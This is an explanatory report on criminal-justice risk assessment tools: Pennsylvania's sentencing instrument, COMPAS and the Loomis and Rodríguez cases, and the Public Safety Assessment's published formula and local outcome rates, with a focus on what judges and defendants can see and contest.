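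Only two of the 15 judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". The sample probably makes the tool look better than it is, since judges who know about risk assessment are more likely to agree to an interview about it. Some judges declined to take part because they knew nothing about it.

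All but two of the judges had misconceptions about the tool. Some believed it showed them risk scores, that it covered cases of driving under the influence, or that they had to do something to generate the result. Several asked Pruss to show them where the notation appeared on the guideline form, which one judge called "the world's least user-friendly form". Another did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

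Over half of the judges said they would have preferred different information at sentencing. Some wanted to know how different sentences affect reoffending, which a risk score does not measure, or wanted a fuller assessment of a person's risks and needs. Some wanted to know how the assessment was derived ("Show me the math"). Others wanted risk categories ("It would be better if they said high, moderate, or low"). One judge wanted to hear only about low-risk defendants, and another only about high-risk ones. Pruss does not count how many judges held each view, so we cannot tell from the interviews whether more of them wanted the method or the categories. A judge could also want both, with a category for everyday use and the calculation for a case that looked wrong.

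### Why judges ignored it

Pruss argues that the explanation lies mainly in how the courts and the Commission work rather than in judges' attitudes to algorithms. The tool was meant to change when judges order presentence reports, but judges had settled habits. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only after trials for serious offences, and some almost never. Nearly half thought the reports unhelpful. In many counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant.

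Ordering a report can also hurt the defendant, because it may take 60 days or longer and a low-risk person facing a short sentence could spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep someone there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Probation departments had received no extra money for the additional reports. One officer had feared "a flood of cases" and was relieved when it did not come.

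Distrust alone does not explain the pattern well, though it was common. About half the judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and several raised racial bias. Yet a narrow majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case. Of four outspoken advocates of risk assessment, only one regularly consulted this tool. Another, a self-described "cheerleader", preferred the more detailed assessment that the county's probation officers already included in their reports. Pruss adds that distrust usually came up late in the interviews, when she asked about other concerns. This is weaker evidence, because an interviewer's questions partly determine when a topic comes up.

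Distrust did matter earlier, though, when objections from the public and the bar led the Commission to remove the score and the labels. What remained was of little use to judges, even those who trusted risk scores.

Fear of losing discretion is a weak explanation, because the notation was only an optional suggestion to order a report. Most judges said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which constrain a sentence far more. Some judges did dislike limits on their discretion. One said within ten seconds that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine volunteered that judges don't like being told what to do, though they did not think this applied to themselves.

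Poor training is a better-supported explanation. Without training, judges may not know that the notation exists, and so cannot follow it. The Commission had promised six months of training and orientation from January 2020, but its staff told Pruss that the pandemic derailed this. Pruss includes poor training in her organisational explanation and thinks the problem went beyond the pandemic. One judge was attending an online training session in the background during their interview with her.

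Still, better training alone would probably not have changed much. The two judges who did consult the tool, though only a small sample, could not name a decision it had affected. Training would have taught judges that the notation meant a report was recommended, but many of them did not want that report.

It is unclear whether judges would have used the full summary proposed in 2018. Pruss doubts that a different design would have achieved much, citing small or short-lived effects of risk tools in other states. The judges' wishes are uncertain evidence, because officials in 2013 also wanted the full scale, and seeing it made no detectable difference to their estimates.

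### Published, but not on the form

The tool's math was already public when a judge asked Pruss for it. Chapter 305 of the Pennsylvania Code, *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument*, has separate sections for the points scale, the outcome rate at each score and a sample form. The Commission also committed to publishing its reports on how it built and tested the tool. The sentencing guidelines, which judges use routinely, are two chapters earlier in the Code.

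The Pennsylvania tool is unusually open in the sense that its published method lets outsiders examine the whole tool without needing to know any defendant's score. The Carnegie Mellon students could test its accuracy, and the bar association and civil rights groups could object to particular factors before the Commission adopted it.

A judge needs to see how the method applies to the defendant being sentenced, but the form gives neither the total nor the points behind it. If the records wrongly attribute an old conviction to the 50-year-old man in the example, his total rises from 4 to 5. The form then shows "NA", so the judge gets no suggestion that the man might suit an alternative sentence, and nothing on the page looks wrong. His lawyer could find the mistake only by knowing that the tool exists, looking up the scale and adding the points by hand.

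The judges' misconceptions suggest that people rarely looked up the method. A judge who had read Chapter 305 would have known that the form showed no scores. Busy officials have little reason to study the weights behind a notation they don't use, so publishing the method could not by itself meet the request that Pruss heard.

### The tool since 2020

The Pennsylvania Code requires the Commission to analyse the tool's impact after its first year, publish information on sentencing patterns and racial impact, and revalidate the tool every three years. Pruss reports that the Commission's initial analysis, presented in 2021, found no effect on sentencing, and that judges had not changed how often they ordered presentence reports. This fits what judges told her. However, the pandemic disrupted the courts during that first year, so the data are a poor guide to the tool's effect in normal times.

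The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing now lists a *Revalidation of Pennsylvania's Sentencing Risk Assessment Instrument* among its reports. Revalidation matters because the scale was built on people sentenced more than 20 years ago, but it does not measure whether judges consult the tool.

In September 2019, eleven state legislators tried to repeal the mandate with *House Bill No. 1799*, which went to the House Judiciary Committee. The 2026 edition of the Pennsylvania Statutes still contains the requirement to adopt a risk assessment tool, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing still presents the 2020 tool as meeting it.

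## COMPAS and the Loomis case: a score whose method is secret

Northpointe, now called equivant, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) and keeps its formula secret, but judges see the scores. Pennsylvania did the opposite, publishing its formula and keeping the score off the judge's form. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and sentencing judges also received its scores, attached to presentence reports. A defendant named Eric Loomis objected, and in 2016 the state's highest court had to decide whether a judge may use a score that neither the judge nor the defendant can recalculate.

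### What the judge sees

A COMPAS score is based on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes the risk part of the report as a chart with three bars, which show the risk of pretrial recidivism, general recidivism and violent recidivism on a scale from 1 to 10. A separate part covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for substance abuse.

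The numbers are deciles. The developer ranks a comparison group by score and divides it into ten equal parts, and a defendant's number shows which part they would fall into. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) gives the cut-offs for one scale, on missed court dates, as 1–4 for low, 5–7 for medium and 8–10 for high. The categories are relative, so about three in ten of the comparison group count as "high" with these cut-offs.

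An official therefore needs outcome rates from somewhere else. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) calculated them for people on probation there. The rearrest rate rose steadily from 9.1% for people with a score of 1 to 64.1% for those with a 10, the highest score. By category, the rates were 16.9% for low risk, 32.7% for medium and 53.8% for high. Wisconsin had no such figures for its own population when Loomis was sentenced, because it had not completed a validation study.

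### What the company publishes and what it withholds

Northpointe publishes part of its method. Its Practitioner's Guide says that the risk scores are based largely on criminal history, with limited use of facts that can change, such as criminal associates and substance abuse. The 2009 guide describes in words what goes into each scale. The scale for missed court dates uses past failures to appear, current charges for failing to appear, earlier trouble on community supervision, general criminal involvement and unstable housing. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) reports that Northpointe developed its pretrial scale on 2,831 felony defendants from a study in Kent County, Michigan.

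What the company withholds is how much each fact counts and how the facts combine into a score. It treats both as trade secrets.

Outside researchers trying to work out how COMPAS calculates its scores compared them with criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and found many people whose scores looked too low for their histories. The researchers could not tell whether someone had entered the wrong facts, the software had miscalculated, or the formula was working as intended.

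### The sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and said he only drove the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The other charges were dismissed, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

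Loomis scored high on all three bars. The presentence report included the scores with a caution that they were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment. The judge also told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

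Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a court using COMPAS does not know how the tool compares a defendant with other people, or even whether those people come from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score.

### How the court answered him

Loomis claimed that the score violated his right to due process because the secret method kept him from checking its accuracy, because his sentence was based on a group rather than on him, and because the tool took his sex into account.

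Loomis's argument about secrecy relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. The US Supreme Court found a violation because the defendant had no chance to deny or explain the information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge and could argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong. The report also listed 21 questions and answers about his record (12 earlier arrests, for example, and four new charges or arrests while on probation), so he could check the answers for mistakes.

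This is a good answer to a complaint about hidden facts, but Loomis was complaining that he couldn't see how the score was calculated. If he had found a mistake in the number of arrests, he could not have told the judge how correcting it would change his score.

On the second claim, the court agreed that a judge could not base a sentence solely on a score derived from group data, but held that the score could be one factor among several. It drew on a 2010 decision by Indiana's supreme court. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that court had reasoned that such scores were a statistically valid way to forecast reoffending and could supplement a judge's evaluation.

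The third claim best shows how secrecy affected the argument. Loomis contended that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it scored men and women identically and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. If the state was right, a woman who scored 8 would probably be less likely to reoffend than a man who scored 8, because women reoffend less on average. Nobody in court could settle which version was right. The justices still concluded that using gender "promotes accuracy", and added that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

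All the justices agreed on the outcome, but Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had refused, without explanation, Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy.

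### The limits and the five warnings

The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score when diverting low-risk people from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the conditions of supervision. Judges may not use the score to decide whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider it when judging whether supervision would be safe, but it may not be the deciding factor. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

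These limits are hard to apply together. A judge choosing between probation and prison largely has to decide whether the person can live safely in the community. The judge may use the score to help answer that question, but not to make the choice that follows from it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, which leaves each judge to decide how the two differ.

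Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits and should carry five warnings. The table pairs each warning with something a judge would still not know after reading it.

| Warning | What the judge would still not know |
|---|---|
| The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and determines scores | How far the score merely repeats the criminal record already in the file |
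| Scores come from group data and can identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk person | The outcome rate for this defendant's group |
| Some studies question whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk | Whether this defendant's score is too high, and by how much |
| The comparison group is national, nobody has completed a validation for Wisconsin, and tools need constant monitoring | How often people with this score reoffend in Wisconsin |
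| Northpointe developed the tool for corrections staff, not for sentencing | How well it works for the uses that the court allows |

The court intended the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but the warnings don't quantify the doubts they raise. A judge can discount every score a little, ignore all scores, or note the warnings and carry on as before, and the text gives no reason to prefer any of these responses. Pollanen's proposal to print how often the label proves correct would at least give the judge a number to work with.

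The warnings are also the same on every report, whether the facts about the defendant are all correct or the arrests listed are someone else's. Even a perfectly written warning could not help a judge tell these two cases apart, so it cannot replace disclosure.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) also criticizes the ruling, for giving judges conflicting guidance. The court praised risk assessment for promoting better outcomes, yet upheld the sentence because the score had made no discernible difference to it. Judges are unlikely to be able to limit a score's influence in the way the court imagined. If a score is acceptable only when it doesn't affect the sentence, there is little reason to report it. A defendant whose sentence it does affect has a strong claim to know how it was produced.

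### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Loomis never showed that his score contained a mistake, but Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York, found one in his. Rebecca Wexler, then at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, told Rodríguez's story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery in which an employee of a car dealership died. Twenty-six years later, he had a job and a place to live lined up, had done years of volunteer work, and had committed no disciplinary infractions in the past decade. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing among other things his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

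New York's version of COMPAS uses a prisoner's official disciplinary record. The staff member doing the assessment also answers question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" For Rodríguez, the staff member ticked yes.

Rodríguez could see the mistake but couldn't find out how it had affected his score, so he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers were identical to his except on question 19. Another man was reassessed with only that answer changed, from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1. This is strong evidence that the question mattered a great deal, but it doesn't prove what Rodríguez's own score would have been without the mistake, because an answer's effect can depend on the other answers.

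He complained in writing, and in September the staff member agreed that the answer should change before his next hearing. He was not reassessed, even after he filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he went back before the board with the same score and argued for parole despite it. This time the board granted it, and he left prison in mid-May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), also by Wexler.

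The secrecy that Wexler blames explains only part of the delay. It forced Rodríguez to reconstruct by hand what the vendor could have quickly told him. But by September the person responsible for the assessment accepted that the answer was wrong, and still nobody ran the tool again. With a published formula, Rodríguez could have calculated a corrected score himself and presented it to the board, but he also needed an official with a duty to fix the record.

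### What a judge needs and what a defendant needs

A judge deciding how much a score should count mainly needs local outcome rates and some idea of how reliable those rates are. An agency can supply both without disclosing the weights in the scoring formula. New York, for example, published rearrest rates for every COMPAS score while Northpointe kept its formula secret.

Loomis's sentencing illustrates an exception. The trial judge said that COMPAS had "reinforced" a conclusion drawn from Loomis's history and the nature of his offences. But the score is based largely on criminal history. If it includes little else, it will agree with the record almost automatically, and a judge who treats that agreement as extra evidence counts the same arrests twice. To avoid this, the judge has to know roughly how much of the score comes from facts already in the file.

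A defendant who wants to contest a score needs to know which facts the tool used and how correcting one would change the score. Loomis knew some of the facts used in his score, but Rodríguez did not know how a correction would affect his. A counterfactual explanation would have told him, because it states which small change in a person's facts would have changed the tool's output. It could have been one sentence, such as "With question 19 answered no, the score would be 1," though the corrected score might instead have been 5 or still 8.

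An agency could run the software again to provide that sentence, without revealing any weights. The vendor might object, correctly in principle, that enough reruns would expose the formula. If a score were a plain weighted sum of 21 answers, 22 well-chosen reruns showing the exact total would be enough to work out every weight. Exposing the COMPAS formula would take many more reruns because COMPAS reports only a number from 1 to 10. An agency could also limit reruns to answers that the defendant has good grounds to dispute.

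Reruns would not help a defendant who thinks the tool itself is unsound, for example because it treats men unfairly or predicts poorly in Wisconsin. To test such a claim, an expert needs the formula, or at least a large set of scores with the facts and outcomes for each person scored.

### Whether warnings change decisions

The Wisconsin court had no evidence that its warnings would work. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested such warnings on 878 laypeople in the United States who had served on juries or had similar experience. The participants judged 50 past cases, estimating the chance that the defendant would reoffend and deciding whether to grant bail. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

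The warnings changed participants' estimates and how confident they felt, but not their bail decisions. They also did not make participants any better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. An estimate can change without changing the decision. For example, someone who would refuse bail at any risk above 40% will refuse it whether the estimate is 60% or 52%.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings more effective. They rewrote them in plain language and told participants how inaccurate the predictions were. In another version, participants saw the prediction before making a decision of their own. The researchers also included more cases of violent crime. Bail decisions hardly changed. Feedback and payment for correct answers had a small effect of doubtful significance. People became clearly less likely to follow the advice only when the researchers also added strong graphical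 warnings, and they then rejected it more often in the cases where it was closer to the truth.

So a stronger warning made people trust the scores less, but it did not make them better at telling which scores to doubt. This fits the argument that a warning cannot help with that if it is identical in every case.

The results may be weak partly because the machine's advice had little influence to undo. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, an earlier experiment on bail with COMPAS cases, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that the advice had only a small effect on laypeople.

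A separate experiment tested only the warning about minority offenders. Its 225 online participants, split into three equal groups, used 40 profiles of defendants from Broward County to predict who would reoffend. Participants were right 54.2% of the time when they saw only the profiles, 51.0% when they also saw the COMPAS scores, and 53.5% when they saw the scores with the warning. The researchers could not distinguish these results from chance. COMPAS itself was right in 65% of the cases.

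In a follow-up, the researchers secretly lowered each score by three points for one group of participants and raised it by three for another, within the limits of the scale. The first group rated the defendants 3.88 on average, and the second rated the same defendants 5.96. Participants were evidently using the scores, even wrong ones, although the scores had not made them more accurate. The follow-up did not test whether a warning would reduce this effect.

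None of these participants was a judge. Judges might respond better to the warning because they see far more cases, have to give reasons, and can ask a lawyer what it means. But they might also stop reading a warning that appears in every file.

### The case for secrecy

Vendors of software for the criminal courts argue that disclosure would let rivals copy their work, leaving companies with less reason to invest in new tools or sell existing ones to governments. Wexler gives the example of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Its developer has told courts that showing the code to the defence would expose the secrets that keep the company solvent. Another argument for secrecy, which Wexler accepts for some police methods, is that people could evade a system they understood. This matters little for most of a COMPAS score, since defendants cannot change their age or past arrests,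 but they might change their interview answers to get a lower score.

The commercial argument for secrecy looks weaker given that some competitors disclose their methods. STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, lets defendants examine its code under a protective order, a court order that forbids them to pass it on. STRmix claims 54% of the American market, and its developer said the business depends on training and support, not on the code. HunchLab, which sells software for predicting where crime will happen, also discloses its inputs and uses open-source code. These products are different from risk scores, though, and a company can disclose its method more easily when its value lies elsewhere.

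Protective orders are the obvious compromise, and civil courts already use them for trade secrets. *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty* (Michaels, 2023) similarly compares criminal proceedings with patent litigation. These orders can fail, because the defence expert may work for a competitor or someone may leak the secret. When a judge ordered Coca-Cola to hand over its formula, the company chose to concede some disputed facts instead. That example suggests a fair rule for criminal cases, which is that the side that wants to keep the secret gives up the benefit of the evidence.

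Justice Abrahamson cited research in which a model using four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests just as well as COMPAS. If that holds generally, using a secret method prevents defendants from checking their scores but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

### What the law requires

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, according to CDT's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017). The Wisconsin ruling therefore stood, including its warnings, and defendants gained no right to see the formula. New York's parole board was still using a version of COMPAS in 2023. That year, Martha Rayner of Fordham University criticized its secrecy in a newspaper commentary whose headline ended, "We're not allowed to know anything about it," according to Fordham Law's *Times Union* (2023).

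By contrast, Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an official bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of certain high-risk systems. These systems include some that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is closer to the reasons a judge might give than to a table of weights. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on such high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest.

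The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) requires an agency that uses a pretrial tool to publish the tool's items, how each one is scored, the weights and any validation studies. A defendant who knows their own answers can then recalculate their score. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*, agencies had to validate their tools by July 2021 and must revalidate them at least every three years.

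Idaho law gives the individual more access to how a score is produced. Under Idaho Statutes' *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019), the public can inspect the records used to build and validate a tool. When a court has considered a score, the parties may review all the calculations and data behind it, and the vendor cannot block them by claiming trade secrecy. Idaho was the first state to pass such a law, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019).

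This would have given Rodríguez what he was looking for, but both states' laws cover only decisions before trial. Idaho Statutes defines a pretrial tool as one that supports recommendations on bail or conditions of release. Loomis was at sentencing and Rodríguez was before a parole board, so neither could have used the law even in Idaho. The law also did not lead to disclosure of COMPAS's method there. MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools* reported that, according to the bill's sponsor, no Idaho county was using COMPAS.

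Since January 2025, Idaho courts have been allowed to consider only pretrial tools that the Idaho Supreme Court has approved. The court's *In re* (2024) approved the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment and the Public Safety Assessment, on condition that both are validated locally within five years. The Public Safety Assessment's formula is public.

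## The Public Safety Assessment: a published formula and what its scores mean

Unlike COMPAS, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has a public formula that a judge can read in a few minutes. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the tool to inform pretrial release decisions. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had adopted it. Researchers there have compared its scores with what defendants later did, and their results help explain why a judge can know every weight in the formula and still be unsure what a score of 4 means.

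### One defendant's scores

The PSA uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current case and record, and requires no interview. It gives separate results for three outcomes that could occur before the case ends: missing a court hearing, being arrested for any new offence, and being arrested for a violent one.

The table shows the points for an invented 26-year-old man. Police arrested him for assault while another charge against him was pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date last year. The weights come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the Arnold Ventures project that helps courts use the tool. Each cell gives his points and the maximum possible.

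| Fact | His answer | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | No | – | 0 of 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | Yes | – | – | 2 of 2 |
| Current offence is violent, and age 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 of 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | Yes | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 of 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 of 1 | – |
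| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 of 1 | – | 1 of 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | None | – | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Missed court in the past two years | Once | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 of 2 | – |
| Total | | 4 of 7 | 5 of 13 | 4 of 7 |

The software then converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6.

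| Score | Missed court points | New arrest points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 |

The man scores 4 on both scales. The judge sees these two scores and a "violence flag", which appears when the third total is four or more points, but does not see that total itself.

Because the formula is public, his lawyer can work out a counterfactual explanation (a later study tried this kind of explanation on eight judges). If a court had dismissed the pending charge the day before his arrest, his new arrest total would be 2 points instead of 5. His new arrest score would drop from 4 to 2, and the flag would disappear. His missed court score would still be 4, because 3 points and 4 points convert to the same score. Glenn Rodríguez learned much less than this about his COMPAS score, and he had to compare notes with other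 prisoners to do it.

### Where the statistics stop

The developers based the weights on about 750,000 cases from some 300 jurisdictions. The weights are the most statistical part of the tool, although people still chose which outcomes to predict, which facts to allow and how to round. They also chose the cutoffs between scores and the four-point threshold for the flag.

The next step is a decision matrix, a local policy that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff typically write together. In Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, a 4 on both scales leads to a recommendation of release with the third of four levels of monitoring, according to Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. That matrix does not use the flag. In a matrix from the City of New Orleans, the same two scores put a person at the fourth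 of five risk levels, and the flag adds a level. With the same record and scores, the invented man would therefore be in the top group in New Orleans but not in Albuquerque.

Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, criticize this step. They examined a sample court report from San Francisco, which listed the defendant's facts and scores and included a table for looking up the recommendation, but did not explain why a given pair of scores led to a given recommendation. They also object that the developers published the weights but not the data or the model behind them.

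The complaint about the matrix seems more serious for a judge. Local researchers can test how well the scores predict without seeing the original data, but no study can show that a defendant with two scores of 4 should get the third level of monitoring. That depends on how the county weighs a missed hearing or a new crime against the burden of supervision. A county could state its reasons for each cell of the matrix, and a judge could then disagree with them. San Francisco's system also had overrides that recommended "do not release" for certain charges, such as murder, whatever the scores, so a judge would be wrong to read that recommendation as a statistical finding.

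In Bernalillo's matrix, a one-point difference in a single score could greatly change the recommendation. For a person with a 5 for missed court and a 4 for new arrest, the matrix recommended the third level of monitoring. For a person with a 5 on both, it skipped the fourth level and recommended "Detain/Max Conditions". In the first group, 27% of people picked up a new charge, compared with 32% in the second.

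### What a 4 means

People can get the same score for very different reasons. A 22-year-old with a pending charge and no convictions gets 5 points on the new arrest scale, which converts to a score of 4. A 40-year-old with no pending charge gets the same score if he has served time and has convictions for a misdemeanour, a felony and a violent offence. A judge who reads the nine answers can tell these two people apart, but still needs to know how often people with a 4 are arrested again to interpret the score.

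In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) calculated outcome rates for 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico's First and Thirteenth Judicial Districts. The table compares these with rates for Bernalillo County and Kentucky. The Bernalillo County rates are calculated from Severson and Ferguson's counts for 22,387 cases. The Kentucky rates cover only the top two scores, and Faddoul and colleagues took them from a 2018 validation study.

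| Outcome and score | Bernalillo County | First and Thirteenth Districts | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court, score 4 | 30% | 37% | – |
| Missed court, score 5 | 38% | 50% | 26% |
| Missed court, score 6 | 45% | 52% | 32% |
| New arrest or charge, score 4 | 23% | 28% | – |
| New arrest or charge, score 5 | 29% | 34% | 20% |
| New arrest or charge, score 6 | 30% | 40% | 26% |

Defendants who scored a 4 in the First and Thirteenth Districts missed hearings and committed new crimes more often than defendants in Kentucky who scored a 6, the highest possible score. A judge who moved from one state to the other and assumed a 4 meant the same thing would badly misjudge defendants' risk.

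These differences may reflect the types of cases counted and the number of hearings held, rather than less reliable defendants in New Mexico. The New Mexico figures cover only felony cases, while most places use the PSA for misdemeanours too. Courts also differ in how many hearings they hold, and each additional hearing is another chance to miss one. In March 2022 New Mexico's Supreme Court ordered status hearings for defendants who were not in custody. Bernalillo's rate of missed court appearances rose from 19.7% before the pandemic to 29.7% during it, so PSA scores corresponded to a higher rate even though the formula had not changed. Severson and Ferguson think the extra hearings were probably the main cause of the increase.

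The rates also describe only people whom judges released, often under supervision. If monitoring works, a high-scoring group will do better than it would have without monitoring. This may be why Bernalillo defendants in the second, third and fourth monitoring levels all missed court at about the same rate, between 28.6% and 29.3%.

A judge who knows only that the tool is "valid" in a district still does not know how often defendants there miss court. The missed court score ranked defendants about equally well in the First and Thirteenth Districts, with AUCs of 0.704 and 0.700, but 35% of defendants missed court in the First District and 21% in the Thirteenth. Some of that gap exists because defendants in the First District had higher scores to begin with.

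Many courts have no local rate to print. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases from six districts but had to drop four districts, mainly because the jail records were unreliable, with some release logs written by hand. The remaining two and Bernalillo are the only districts with usable rates, out of the 12 that use the tool. The researchers recommend giving officials predicted probabilities along with the scores and telling them how uncertain those probabilities are.

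Local validation can also cast doubt on a weight. The PSA adds 2 points to the new arrest total of anyone aged 22 or younger. In Bernalillo, being that young had no detectable relationship with new crime in either the 2021 or the 2024 study. If the invented man were 22 instead of 26, those points would raise his new arrest score to 5 and his recommendation to the fourth level of monitoring. His lawyer could reasonably ask the judge to discount those points, an argument that is possible only because the weights are public. The argument might fail in the First and Thirteenth Districts, where age did matter. Severson and Ferguson advise the courts to study the age items further and then perhaps revise or remove them. But the tool's terms of use forbid changing the points, so the county can correct for the age weight only in its matrix or in the courtroom.

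### The violence flag

The flag has the most alarming name on the form and is the PSA's weakest prediction. The man in the example gets one although he has never been convicted of a violent offence. Two of his four points come from the new assault charge, which is still unproven.

Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, followed 15,134 felony defendants released in Bernalillo County between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 453 had both the flag and a new arrest score of 6. The table shows the most serious kind of new charge each of the 453 faced before their case ended.

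| New charge | Flag and a score of 6 | All released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 7% | 3% |
| Violent misdemeanour | 5% | 2% |
| Non-violent offence | 17% | 13% |
| None | 71% | 82% |

The flag and the top score together identify people about twice as likely as the average released defendant to face a violent felony charge, which is useful to know when setting conditions of release. But 93% of these people faced no such charge. A judge who reads "violence" on a form could easily think that most of these people would be charged, because the word doesn't indicate how likely that is.

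In Bernalillo, 8.7% of all people with a flag faced a new violent charge, compared with 4.0% of those without one. Across the First and Thirteenth Districts, the figures were 12.7% with a flag and 4.7% without. In Kentucky, only 3 to 4% of people with the two highest violence scores had a new violent arrest. Most violence also comes from people without the flag, because there are many more of them. By the Bernalillo figures, they account for about seven in ten of the cases with a new violent charge.

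Detaining everyone in the group of 453 would have meant holding about 14 people who were not charged with a violent felony for each one who was. By the formula for cut-offs, that is worthwhile only if one such felony is at least 14 times as bad as one needless detention. Some people would accept that ratio. When Moore and colleagues first published such figures, a spokesperson for the governor replied that nearly 100 defendants charged with violent felonies meant nearly 100 victims and their families.

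The 7% is also an imperfect measure of danger. It misses assaults that victims don't report to the police, which are about half of all aggravated assaults, and it includes some charges that are unfounded. Judges in the county granted roughly half of prosecutors' requests for detention, so some of the most dangerous people with a flag were probably in jail and never entered the data.

Part of the flag's weakness comes from reducing a six-level violence score to yes or no. In Bernalillo the score had an AUC of 0.623, while the flag had an AUC of 0.571. For Black defendants the flag's AUC was 0.530, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. They suggest that the courts consider showing judges the violence score instead, but the terms of use require courts to report this result as a flag. A court could still print an explanation next to the flag, such as "About 9 in 100 people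 with this flag faced a new violent charge, compared with 4 in 100 without it."

Bernalillo's flag begins at a violence score of 4 according to the official guide, but at 5 according to a footnote in the 2024 study. The footnote may be a mistake. If it is right, the invented man would not be flagged in Albuquerque.

### What the judge's report contains

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires every report to show the defendant's result on each of the nine facts, the two scores, and whether there is a flag. This is much more than Pennsylvania's sentencing form gives a judge. The requirement does not cover points, so a judge may have to check the table to learn that the pending charge added three. Staff must use software to calculate the scores because hand calculation leads to mistakes, but a lawyer can check the result by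 hand.

Practice is less consistent across pretrial tools in general. The Media Mobilizing Project interviewed officials in 32 jurisdictions and found that in 20 of them, the judge and both lawyers could see the results. Some courts gave the judge a breakdown of the facts, while others gave only a risk level and a recommendation. In Alachua County, Florida, everyone heard the scores for the first time when someone read them out in court. According to Stanford Law School, Kentucky's version of the PSA converts the results into levels such as low, moderate and high because state law requires risk levels.

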